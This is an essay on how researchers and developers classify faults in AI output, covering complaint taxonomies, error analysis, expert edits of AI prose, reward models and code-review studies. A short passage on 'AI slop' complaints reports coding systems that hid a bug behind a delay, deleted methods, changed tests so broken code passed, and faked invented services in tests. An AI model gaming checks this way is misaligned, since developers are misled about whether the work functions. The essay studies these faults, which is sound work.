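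A list also has to work on material that wasn't used to write it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted 705 user reports of failures in open-source language models. Two people independently coded a random fifth of the reports, and the team grouped the codes into a list and tested it on reports it had not yet used. Agreement between annotators was above 0.92, close to perfect. But the team had first discussed its disagreements over 50 pilot reports, so the score does not measure how well a newcomer would do with only the written definitions.

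Beesetty ran a test closer to that. Native speakers of 11 languages judged a sample of the mathematics answers, using a short definition of compositional collapse and one example. They almost always agreed with the language model on whether an answer was correct. But their agreement with it on whether a wrong answer showed compositional collapse was only 0.093 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Beesetty also had a second native speaker of each language rate the same wrong answers, and the two groups of people agreed at 0.659, excluding 21 answers that the second group found unclear. This suggests that the category was not too vague to use. When he gave the language model the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.636, so most of the earlier disagreement had come from the wording of the model's instructions.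 Both groups of people saw the same example, though, and they may have agreed partly because it steered them to the same narrow reading.

The disagreements also exposed a translation error. The Bengali and Chinese versions of a problem about dogs left out the fact that some of the puppies had spots. Models answered the question as written, but the inspecting model counted their omission of the spots as an error. It found compositional collapse in 27 of 32 such answers, while the two groups of people found it in 4 and 8. It is therefore useful to ask what a complaint is about, even when it comes from a machine.

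### What developers mean by "AI slop"

The invented complaints divided fairly neatly. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) applied the same method to real ones. On 26 and 27 September 2025, the team searched the technology site Hacker News and three programming forums on Reddit for the exact phrase "ai slop". They kept 15 documents containing 1,154 posts. One author open-coded five documents and produced 40 codes, which the team merged into 8. Another author then revised the codebook ten times with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ended with 15 codes. Claude Code also assigned the codes to posts. An author checked every label and changed 234 of them. The final corpus had 1,603 labels.

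One code, sarcastic scepticism, marks the tone of a post. A computer program grouped the other 14 into three clusters, using links the authors had drawn between related codes.

| Cluster | Codes | Main objects |
|---|---|---|
| Review friction | AI content detection, reviewer burden, trust erosion, developer accountability, slop mitigations | reviewers' workload and teams' responses |
| Quality degradation | AI limitations, codebase degradation, knowledge ecosystem degradation, producer comprehension gap, skill atrophy | output, and people's knowledge and skills |
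| Forces and consequences | structural drivers, mandated AI adoption, craft erosion, workforce disruption | employers, incentives and the job market |

Only quality degradation is mainly about output, and it also includes comprehension gaps and skill atrophy, which are about the people who use the tools. Review friction includes some complaints related to output, such as those about enormous changes. It also includes signs that reviewers use to recognise AI-generated code, such as emojis in the comments, but these are not necessarily faults. The most frequent code was structural drivers, with 256 posts about matters such as cost-cutting and rewards for sheer quantity, followed by AI limitations, with 227.

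Even the codes about output are too broad to serve as failure types. Posts coded as "AI limitations" describe AI systems that added a delay to hide a bug, deleted methods instead of repairing them, or changed tests so that broken code would pass. One system invented external services and then wrote fake versions of them for its tests. A team that wanted to measure these faults would have to recode the posts in finer detail.

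The posts also can't show how common any fault is. People who write "AI slop" have already decided that the output is bad, and the search missed critics who used other words and most people who were satisfied. The researchers removed a sixteenth document because it was about using AI successfully. That made sense for their question but would be a serious mistake when estimating error rates. A fault may also attract many posts because it is annoying or funny rather than common. Baltes and his co-authors say that their code frequencies do not generalise to developers as a whole.

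The list may already be out of date in places. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes et al., 2026) describes what happened at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In January 2026, its maintainers stopped paying for security reports because unfounded AI-generated ones were taking up too much time. By October, the maintainer Daniel Stenberg reported that invented vulnerabilities had largely disappeared. The reports were now often accurate but hundreds of lines long, convoluted and repetitive. Stenberg does not call these reports slop, since they identify real problems, but the paper does, since their length wastes reviewers' time. By October, a codebook written in January would have listed the wrong main fault, and the people applying it would have had to agree on what "slop" covered.

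A stricter rule for choosing sources removes some of the hearsay. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) studied people who build software by describing it to an AI system and barely reviewing the code. They excluded sources that offered only general opinions and didn't describe anyone working this way, then drew 518 accounts from the remaining 101 sources. They also excluded experienced developers who checked the code properly, since that isn't vibe coding. The accounts are therefore better evidence about careless use than about what a skilled programmer would encounter. A team that wants to learn how often a fault occurs has to start from outputs instead of complaints.

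### Error analysis

Developers who build products on language models use a procedure called error analysis, which starts from the outputs. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe the version they teach in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*. Shreya Shankar also led the study that named criteria drift.

The team first collects traces, which are complete records of what the user, the model and any tools did in a session. An expert in the subject reads them and writes notes on whatever seems wrong, then groups the notes into failure types and counts each type. The expert should annotate at least 30 traces before seeing any suggestions from an AI system, because they could bias the expert's judgment. An AI system can then search the other traces for similar faults, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggested fault. Husain and Shankar recommend about 100 varied traces, and more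 if new faults are still turning up.

Two of their shortcuts affect the counts. They suggest beginning with the first fault in each trace, because early errors often cause later ones, but this makes faults that usually come late look rarer than they are. They also recommend choosing varied traces, which helps the team find more kinds of fault, but the team can't use a sample full of unusual cases to estimate how often ordinary users meet each one. A team that wants a rate should take a separate random sample and check it for every fault on the list.

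Their longer guide, *AI Evals*, advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading examples, since reviewers checking boxes overlook whatever the rubric leaves out. It also tells reviewers to record faults that the model did not cause. If a customer-service system tells a customer that an order has shipped but can't look up the tracking link, the reviewer notes the missing link. This is compatible with sorting complaints by what they are about, because the answer is worse without the link whatever the cause, which the team can work out later.

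Husain and Shankar advise appointing one expert, a "benevolent dictator", as the final authority on quality. They argue that a single expert avoids endless disputes, and that needing five experts to judge one conversation suggests the product's scope is too broad. They make an exception for large organisations that work across several fields or cultures.

The two authors teach this method commercially. *AI Evals* grew out of questions from a course that has reached more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, and Husain's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* draws on his work with over 30 companies. They have probably seen more teams try the method than most academic researchers, but they also profit when teams believe the method is necessary. They present their recommendations as "sharp opinions" from experience, not as experimental results.

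The advice seems sound for a small team that would otherwise do nothing. But an expert working alone never finds out which definitions make sense only to them. One expert can also miss what other users need, as the mathematics teachers did when none of them asked for diagrams. An easy precaution is to have one expert write the codebook and a second person apply it to about 30 new outputs.

### From free comments to metrics

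Reading and sorting hundreds of comments takes a long time, so several groups have tried to automate it. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) uses comments on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as finding a product on a website.

In AutoLibra, one language model breaks each comment into separate points and links each point to what the agent did. For example, "It made a good itinerary but froze at the end" contains one positive point and one negative. A second model groups similar points into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behavior. An LLM judge then marks every agent run as good, bad or not applicable on each metric. Finally, another model compares the judge's marks with the points people made.

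Two measures summarise the comparison:

coverage = human points that match one of the judge's marks ÷ all human points

redundancy = judge's marks that match no human point ÷ all the judge's good and bad marks

Suppose people made 50 points and the judge gave 100 good or bad marks. If 40 of the points match a mark, coverage is 80%, and if 60 of the marks match none of the points, redundancy is 60%. AutoLibra generates lists of different lengths, keeps those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and picks the one with the lowest redundancy.

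The best coverage ranged from 60% for simulated social conversations to 88% for web tasks, and it fell by less than five percentage points on comments that AutoLibra had not used. The metrics were often more specific than existing categories. For example, AutoLibra divided "navigation stuck", a label researchers had given to many web failures, into four metrics, including error recovery and handling of access barriers. It missed cases where agents failed to understand what was on the screen, because it received the runs only as text.

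People checked samples from three of the stages and approved at least 90% on average. They did not check the grouping, which needs the most judgment of any stage, because sorting more than 400 points by hand would have taken too long. Five of the authors wrote most of the comments and were instructed to be specific, so comments from irritated users may be less specific than the ones tested here.

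Both measures have limits. Coverage treats every point alike, so a list can score well even if it omits a fault that could injure someone. Redundancy penalizes metrics that detect faults people failed to mention, though a team may want those metrics. Both measures are good for comparing lists drawn from the same comments, but a team should also read the points that the higher-scoring list leaves out.

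*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a list of failure types without human comments. The system proposes the types from an agent's traces and accepts the list once four language models apply it consistently to new traces. The researchers note that consistency does not make the list correct. Models can share a mistake, since in Beesetty's study a second language model agreed more with the original inspector than with the people. Cemri and colleagues therefore also compared their labels with those of human experts. Agreement was 0.682 on Cohen's kappa, against 0.516 for a list written by hand.

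The lists for six different fields had only 14% of their failure types in common on average, which supports building a list for each field instead of borrowing a general one. Researchers have done this for prose, producing an expert taxonomy of slop and a seven-category list based on writers' edits.

### Error reports written by models

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to produce the whole error report. For each failure, the model receives the task, the correct answer and the failed output, and describes the most important fault. It then goes through these descriptions one at a time, adding each to an existing fault type or starting a new one. The result is a list of fault types with the number of failures in each.

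The strongest models named the same fault as the person in about two thirds of roughly 300 outputs that the researchers had analysed by hand. The models' grouping of faults matched the person's much less closely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping, GPT-4o scored 0.14 on real faults and 0.73 on synthetic ones, which the researchers had made by having GPT-4o reword a fixed list. Recognising rewordings is probably easier than deciding whether two different faults belong together. The low score doesn't prove that the model's groups were bad, because two people might sort the same faults differently.

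The reports were still useful. For one task about dates, the largest group was 29 correct answers that the marking program had rejected because they included the date as well as the letter of the right option. The developers needed to fix the instructions or the marking, which they could not have learned from a score alone.

A more serious problem for craft-level complaints is that the models tended to invent faults in correct outputs. Chirkova and her co-authors avoided this by giving the models only outputs that had already scored badly on an automatic measure. No such measure exists for a padded article or a buried finding, so an expert would have to pick the bad examples first. The study used GPT-4o and other models of its time, and newer ones may invent fewer faults.

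Models also seem better at identifying broad categories than fine ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models that labelled whole debates between AI systems sometimes recognised the broad kind of failure but struggled with the specific one. In an example from *AI Evals*, users keep complaining about "lag" and a model files their comments under "performance issues", so the team may never notice that slow replies are the problem.

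Researchers who took part in discussions for *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) warned that people who skip open coding, in which they read and label the raw data themselves, never become familiar with their material. That would make it hard for them to notice when a model had grouped comments badly. One reasonable approach is for a person to code the first few dozen comments, then correct the groups and labels a model proposes.

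### Whose complaint, and about which request?

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the list of faults should be the same for every user, as it has been so far. The paper studies vibe-testing, in which people judge a model informally by trying it on their own tasks. Of the 51 volunteers who answered its survey, most of them technical, 82% had done this and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

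The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They used language models to help sort what the testers did into 7 input dimensions and 11 output dimensions. Input dimensions describe the request, such as the type of task, how much the tester leaves unsaid, and how tight the constraints are. Output dimensions describe what the tester looks for in the answer, such as clarity, mental effort and fit with the tester's way of working. These dimensions are broader than failure types. For example, a developer who learns that a model's answers lack clarity would still need to know what made them unclear.

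To test whether the dimensions matter, the researchers invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and gave each a set of weighted criteria. A language model rewrote standard programming problems as each user might phrase them. LLM judges compared two models' answers from that user's point of view, but a correct answer always beat an incorrect one. As a control, the researchers reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. The table shows the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against the older GPT-4o on one set of problems.

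| Invented user | Original prompts | Reworded prompts (control) | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

The original prompts did not mention the user, so only the criteria differ from row to row in that column. Changing the criteria was enough to change the winner, as the judges preferred GPT-4o for the beginner and GPT-5.1 for the advanced developer. Personalising the prompt as well changed the beginner's result completely. By default, GPT-5.1 often gave short answers that went straight to the solution, and a prompt in a beginner's words apparently led it to give a more suitable answer. Personalised prompts made much less difference in the comparison between two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

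The effect of the criteria is better supported than the effect of the prompts. Six graduate students compared some of the same answers and agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. Agreement was lower on personalised prompts, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. Personalising a prompt also changed its length and constraints. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and served as one of the judges, though results were mostly similar when a Qwen model did the rewriting.

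A codebook should record who the output was for and what they had asked. "It doesn't explain anything" is a fair complaint from a student who asked for help with a loop, but an experienced programmer who asked for one line of code may want exactly that answer. If the researcher files both reactions under "explanation" without this context, the AI's developers will not know whether to make the answers longer or shorter.

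## What do an expert's corrections and rejections reveal?

If the student and the programmer had each rewritten that answer instead of complaining about it, the developers could have seen that one wanted it longer and the other shorter. Experts make corrections like this every day at work, without having to put a rule into words. Editors cut AI drafts, translators repair machine translations (a task called post-editing), clinicians amend notes before signing them, and programmers ask for changes to code or reject it.

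A correction also carries more information than a rating. When an editor gives an AI article 4 out of 10, the developers learn only that it is poor. If the editor instead deletes the third paragraph, they learn where the fault was and how the editor would fix it, though they may have to guess whether the paragraph was dull or untrue. They also have a worse and a better version of the same article.

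Pairing a draft with an expert's corrected version is useful for training because the two differ only where the expert changed something. Companies usually collect preferences by showing people two outputs and asking which is better. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) object that two separate outputs can differ in so many ways that the choice reveals little, and that both may be bad.

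### Counting the changes

The simplest measure of a correction is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Researchers count these in characters or in words. To compare long texts with short ones, translation researchers divide by length:

post-editing effort = edits ÷ words in the corrected version

If a translator changes "The meeting will find place on Monday" to "The meeting will take place on Monday", that is one edit in seven words, or 0.14 edits per word.

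Neither number measures how much a change matters. In the clinical note that confused two drugs, changing Kyleena back to Kerendia takes one edit. Changing "I beg you to accept, Madam, the expression of my distinguished sentiments" to "Yours sincerely" takes 12 edits and leaves two words, so the effort is 6. Yet a translator would make that change in seconds, and the original wording would at worst have amused the reader. "Effort" is also a misleading name, because it doesn't include the time an expert spends checking passages that they leave unchanged.

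### Eighteen writers and 8,035 edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu built a collection of corrected AI prose called LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished". They began with paragraphs written by people, mostly fiction from the *New Yorker*, with some travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice columns. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a writing instruction, such as "What does Becky do when she finds herself too keyed up to be hungry?" GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 then each answered about a third of the instructions, producing 1,057 paragraphs in total, of about 200 words each. The prompt told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

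Eight writers with training in creative writing first edited 25 paragraphs each. They highlighted each faulty stretch of text (an "error span"), rewrote it, and labelled the fault in their own words. They made roughly 1,600 edits and used 50 different labels. As with the programmers' complaints, many labels meant much the same thing. One writer used "Show don't tell" for what another called "Unnecessary because implied". Two of the researchers grouped the labels independently, discussed their groupings, and kept the seven categories that contained labels from at least four of the eight writers.

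| Category | What the writers objected to |
|---|---|
| Cliché | Worn-out phrases and images, such as a realization that settles "like a heavy blanket" |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Repeating a point, or explaining what the reader can infer |
| Purple prose | Language too elaborate for what it conveys |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences and missing transitions |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where the reader needs something to picture |
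| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Ill-fitting or inelegant wording, such as "seemed to hover" for "hovered" |
| Tense inconsistency | Shifts between past and present |

Next, 18 writers, including three of the original eight, edited the whole collection over two and a half months. They made 8,035 edits and had to assign each one to a category. They chose "Other" only 10 times, and when asked, all of them said that nothing was missing from the list. This is good evidence that the list works on new material, but the researchers had trained the writers on the seven categories, and some are very broad. Awkward word choice and phrasing, which could describe almost any sentence an editor wants to change, accounted for 28% of the edits. Poor sentence structure accounted for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18%, and clichés for 17%, despite the instruction to avoid them.

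The researchers also checked whether the corrections were improvements. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of paragraphs they had not worked on: the AI original, a writer's edit, and an edit by a language model that had seen examples of the writers' changes. Without knowing how the versions differed, they ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time, with the model's edit usually in between. The model rewrote spans marked by a writer in half of the paragraphs and chose the spans itself in the other half, but the rankings were almost the same. So the model could find passages to improve about well enough, but its rewriting held it back. The writers' replacement sentences might therefore help it more than a list of faults would.

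### How much the amount of editing depends on the editor

After editing a paragraph, each writer scored both the original and the edited version from 1 to 10. Originals that scored 2 received 10.2 edits on average, and those that scored 10 received 2.4. Across individual paragraphs, however, the correlation between initial score and edit distance was only −0.31, so either one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. A team that measured quality by edit distance would therefore misjudge many paragraphs.

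Editors have different habits. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph, while the others made 6.0 and 6.3. Writers also scored differently. One of the 18 writers typically gave an unedited paragraph a 7 and another gave a 2, so Chakrabarty and colleagues rescaled each writer's scores before comparing them.

The three writers agreed more about where the faults were than about what to call them. They scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 means that one writer's spans lie entirely inside another's, but only 0.23 when the category also had to match. All three objected to numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and replaced it, while the third called it redundant exposition and deleted it. Both labels are reasonable, since a stale comparison often adds nothing. If a team has to choose, the place an expert marked is usually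 safer evidence than the label.

### Would the writers have found the same faults in human prose?

The writers knew that the paragraphs were AI-generated, and they edited no human paragraphs for comparison. A writer who expects clichés from AI may look harder for them. A human paragraph might also have received eight edits, because a paid editor tends to find something to change. The study shows what these writers would change in AI prose, but not whether those faults are more common there than in human prose.

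Chakrabarty and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a comparison of wording in the AI paragraphs and the published originals. "Unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs, and phrases such as "sense of" and "mix of" were frequent in them but rare or absent in the originals. These patterns appeared in the output of all three models. But a difference in wording is not necessarily a fault, and professional editors had already worked on the originals, while the AI paragraphs were first drafts. Several writers also said that AI text needed more editing than human text. They may be right, but testing this would require editors to correct both kinds without knowing which is which.

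### Turning edits into a reward model

A second paper, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), used the edits to train a reward model, which predicts quality scores. Each of 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs became four training examples. Two asked the model which paragraph was better, once with the edited version second and once with it first, so that the model could not succeed by always choosing the same position. The other two each showed one paragraph and asked for the writer's adjusted score. The best reward model started from ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model that reads text but does not generate it.

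LAMP has 1,282 pairs in the second paper, compared with 1,057 paragraphs in the first. Some of the difference may come from the 50 paragraphs that three writers edited, since each can yield three pairs instead of one. That would add only 100 pairs, so the other 125 may be later additions. The count of 8,035 edits is for the smaller collection.

To test the reward model, the researchers assembled the Writing Quality Benchmark, which contains 4,729 judgments about which of two texts is better written. The judgments come from five existing datasets, four based on experts and one on the public. The table shows how often the reward model and three other systems picked the same text as the people. Random guessing would match their choice 50% of the time.

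| Texts compared | Judgments | Reward model | GPT-4o | o3 | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human texts (Synthetic Mirror) | 1,120 | 99.8% | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Longer pieces, AI and human (Art or Artifice) | 144 | 80.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions (LAMP) | 1,206 | 72.6% | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Two human texts (Style Mimic) | 300 | 67.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
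| Chatbot answers judged by the public (LM Arena) | 1,959 | 51.0% | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five datasets | 4,729 | 74.3% | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

The reward model's overall accuracy of 74% depends heavily on the first row. The average gives every dataset equal weight, and if each judgment counted equally, the figure would be about 70%. The detector in the last column, a commercial tool called Pangram, only estimates whether AI wrote a text, yet it reached 65%. So a system can do well on this benchmark by recognising AI prose and marking it down, a prejudice that an evaluation of craft should avoid. The reward model seems to have learned more than that. On pairs of human texts, where recognising AI is no help, it agreed with the experts 67.3% of the time, while the detector did no better than chance.

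General language models did poorly. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.7% overall and DeepSeek-R1 scored 46.0%. GPT-4o's average was slightly below chance, but it consistently disagreed with the experts in the first row, where it chose the AI text over the human one in more than nine out of ten comparisons. OpenAI's o3 did this much less often and came close to the detector's overall score. Newer models have replaced every model in the study, and given how much o3 differed from GPT-4o, these results are a poor guide to how well a current model would judge prose.

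The reward model failed entirely to predict the public's judgments. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that these judgments are noisy. People who ask a chatbot for help may also want different things from writing than a creative writing graduate does, in which case a model trained on the graduate's corrections is measuring quality for the wrong reader.

### Do experts agree with the reward model's scores?

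The researchers next had language models write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Models trained on the LAMP edits revised each draft 20 times, and the reward model scored the revisions. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision. The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the first draft.

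When comparing two texts, experts preferred the one with the higher score in 66% of cases, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. A single expert had only a 55% chance of agreeing with the reward model when the scores were within half a point of each other, and an 80% chance when they were more than three points apart. A developer could reasonably use the scores to discard bad drafts, but a difference between averages of 6.3 and 6.1 on a handful of texts is too small to justify choosing one version of a writing system over another. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 revisions also favours any text that the reward model overrates.

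A later experiment in the paper deserves more caution. The reward model had been trained only on AI paragraphs and edits of them, so the researchers added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 by creative writing students who had published in literary magazines, all scored 7.5. After this training, the model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and various language models between 4.8 and 6.6 for pieces written from short prompts. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that language models write poorly without good material to work from. But the researchers had assigned the scores for those 180 paragraphs according to who wrote them, without an editor scoring them, and the five authors in the training data were also among those in the comparison. At least part of the gap therefore comes from how they trained the model.

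### When working code fails review

Corrections are readily available in code review, where maintainers read a proposed change and either merge it into the project or explain what is wrong. A fix that passes every automated test but fails review is especially informative, because the tests have ruled out many ordinary bugs.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small early study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff, who were not maintainers of either project, then reviewed 15 of the fixes and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems such as code that was hard to maintain.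 One had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. The other kinds of fault were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, though four fixes are too few to be sure.

The staff also estimated how long a person would need to make each fix acceptable. The four that passed would need 26 minutes of work on average, while the original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks. METR calls these estimates very rough, but repair time is arguably a better way to measure post-editing effort, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes finding the one line that needs to change.

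In METR's larger 2026 study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. They had to choose a main reason for each rejection: the fix did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. These reasons showed progress that was not visible in the acceptance rates. Maintainers accepted hardly any more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone, where the older model's code had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

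METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the AI systems to write any. A normal review would probably have been harsher, because all four passing fixes in the earlier study lacked tests. After METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 18 percentage points below the test pass rate for one project and 43 points below it for another. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so it is hard to tell whether this difference came from the projects' standards or the individual reviewers'.

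### Newer models and written review standards

Current models solve nearly all the problems in the benchmark that METR used. Vals AI, which evaluates models independently, reports that Claude Opus 5 solves at least 90% of the problems at every level of difficulty. The benchmark's tests can no longer distinguish between the best models, so reviewers' standards matter more. But few organisations have the resources for maintainers to read every fix from every new model.

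One way around this is to have the maintainers write down their standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. They separated blockers, which would stop them from merging the code, from less serious faults, which would only lower its score. Software tests and language models then apply these criteria.

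In one task, the AI system has to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning that a program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same message either way, but if a programmer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. Only the next person to change the code will notice the fault, as with the shop's price calculation in four places.

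The newest version of the benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has harder tasks and more criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. A fix that fails any blocker gets zero, and any other fix gets a weighted mark for the criteria it meets, so these scores are not the shares of fixes that a maintainer would merge. Cognition also sells an AI coding tool, Devin, which gives it a commercial interest in how such tools are measured. Another company's benchmark, from Snorkel AI (2026), gives separate figures for code that passes behavioral tests and code that is also "tasteful", meaning that it avoids bloat and follows the project's practices. Separate figures are more useful here because FrontierCode's single score doesn't distinguish wrong code from badly written code, so it can't show how much of the gap that METR found between tests and reviewers still exists.

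### Rejected for some other reason

METR's reviewers had to give a reason for each rejection. In ordinary work, people often don't. For example, maintainers marked the 439 pull requests as AI slop without explaining why. Studies of larger samples have found that many rejections have little to do with the code.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* examined 600 rejected pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI coding tools. The largest group were closed without serious human review, often automatically after a long period of inactivity. Another 31% were rejected because of problems with the pull request itself, such as duplicating existing work or adding an unwanted feature. One maintainer complained, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Only 22% were rejected because of the code, mostly because it failed automated checks. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes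 Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) likewise found that the most common reason for rejecting 306 AI fixes was that they were no longer relevant, for example because they had been inactive for too long or somebody else had solved the problem.

Objections to AI as such are also hard to count from these records. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers openly expressed distrust of AI-written code in 1.8% of rejections. But most of the rejected changes were closed without feedback or for inactivity, and nobody knows how many of the silent maintainers shared that distrust. Reconstructing reasons afterwards is slow, whereas a reviewer could have recorded the reason in a few seconds at the time. For *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), Alam, Mondal and Roy spent about 100 hours sorting 326 unmerged fixes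 into 12 reasons, or roughly 18 minutes per fix.

Acceptance is not a reliable sign of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged AI changes that were meant to make software faster. Only 18 delivered a clear improvement by the study's criterion, and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. Of 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show that the fix worked. FrontierCode checks for this fault by running the AI system's own tests on the original code and requiring them to fail.

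Human-written code that maintainers have accepted can also have hidden faults. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged. Cognition says its audits frequently uncovered subtle cases that the merged code had not handled, and in one instance a security hole. If developers trained a reward model to treat every merged change as good and every closed one as bad, its scores would reflect both the quality of the code and how busy the maintainers had been.

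### What experts leave uncorrected

Edits don't show every fault. The LAMP writers saw one paragraph at a time, so they could not have noticed that a story repeated itself two pages later or ended in the wrong place. Some faults are too deep to fix by editing. An editor who receives an article on the wrong subject will send it back, which leaves no edits, or start again, which leaves too many to show what was wrong. Experts can't fix other faults because they lack the information. The doctor who was there can easily see that the note about the child with a metabolic disease leaves out a half-hour conversation, but no colleague could write it back in. Teams that collect corrections should record "sent back" and "rewritten from scratch" as separate outcomes and ask for a reason each time.

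Corrections also reflect personal taste. About 30% of the LAMP edits that were not deletions changed the meaning of the text, by the researchers' admittedly fuzzy measure. In one, a writer replaced a vague phrase about "unsaid words" with what the character had not told the others, that her boyfriend was black. The new sentence is much better, but another writer would have invented a different secret. The edit shows developers that the original was vague, not that stories need this particular detail. If several experts edit the same text, the places that most of them change are probably faults, but their replacements need not agree. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard the variety in the writers' edits as a good thing, and a model that learned only the most popular replacement for each phrase would soon develop new clichés.

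Time pressure affects the number and type of corrections. The LAMP writers earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs that usually took three hours, or about seven minutes per paragraph. The researchers warn that tiredness and boredom may have made later edits less thorough. They recorded the edits in order, so one could check whether the writers changed less toward the end of a batch.

A clinician with a waiting room full of patients has little time to edit an AI-written note. They might correct the name of a drug and leave four paragraphs of padding, and anyone who counted their edits would conclude that AI notes have a problem with drug names but not with length. Unchanged text may be good, tolerable, or unread. To tell these apart, a hospital could pay a few clinicians to correct a small random sample of notes as fully as they would like, then compare the results with what their colleagues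 normally change before signing.

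## How can a fault in the output be told apart from dislike of AI?

A clinician who amends an AI-drafted note knows that software drafted it, and the writers who edited the LAMP paragraphs knew that language models had written them. That knowledge can affect what people object to. For example, an editor who thinks a language model wrote a travel article may cut the sentence "The old harbor is a place where past and present meet" as empty, but might keep it if a trusted colleague wrote the article.

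The sentence is equally weak in both articles, so only the editor's belief about the author has changed the judgment. That is attribution bias, but it doesn't make the complaint wrong. The editor may be too harsh on AI or too kind to colleagues. Researchers measure the effect of such beliefs by keeping the work the same and changing what raters think about its origin.

### Thirty retellings of a quarrel on a bus

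In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau told one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. They showed 556 people five pairs each and asked which version fitted the style better. One group saw no author labels, another saw the true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task. The table shows how often the judges chose GPT-4's version.

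| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions. True labels removed that preference, and swapped labels increased it. Since the texts were the same, the labels caused the gap of 13.7 percentage points between the true-label and swapped-label results. A team that had tested only with true labels would have concluded that readers had no preference.

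Some of the gap may reflect respect for a famous author, because the label on the human version named Queneau. Haverals and Martin repeated the test, only with the AI models, using the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and got much the same result.

The 13 AI models' gap was 34.3 points, and every model was more biased than the people. Anyone who uses an LLM judge should therefore avoid telling it who wrote the text.

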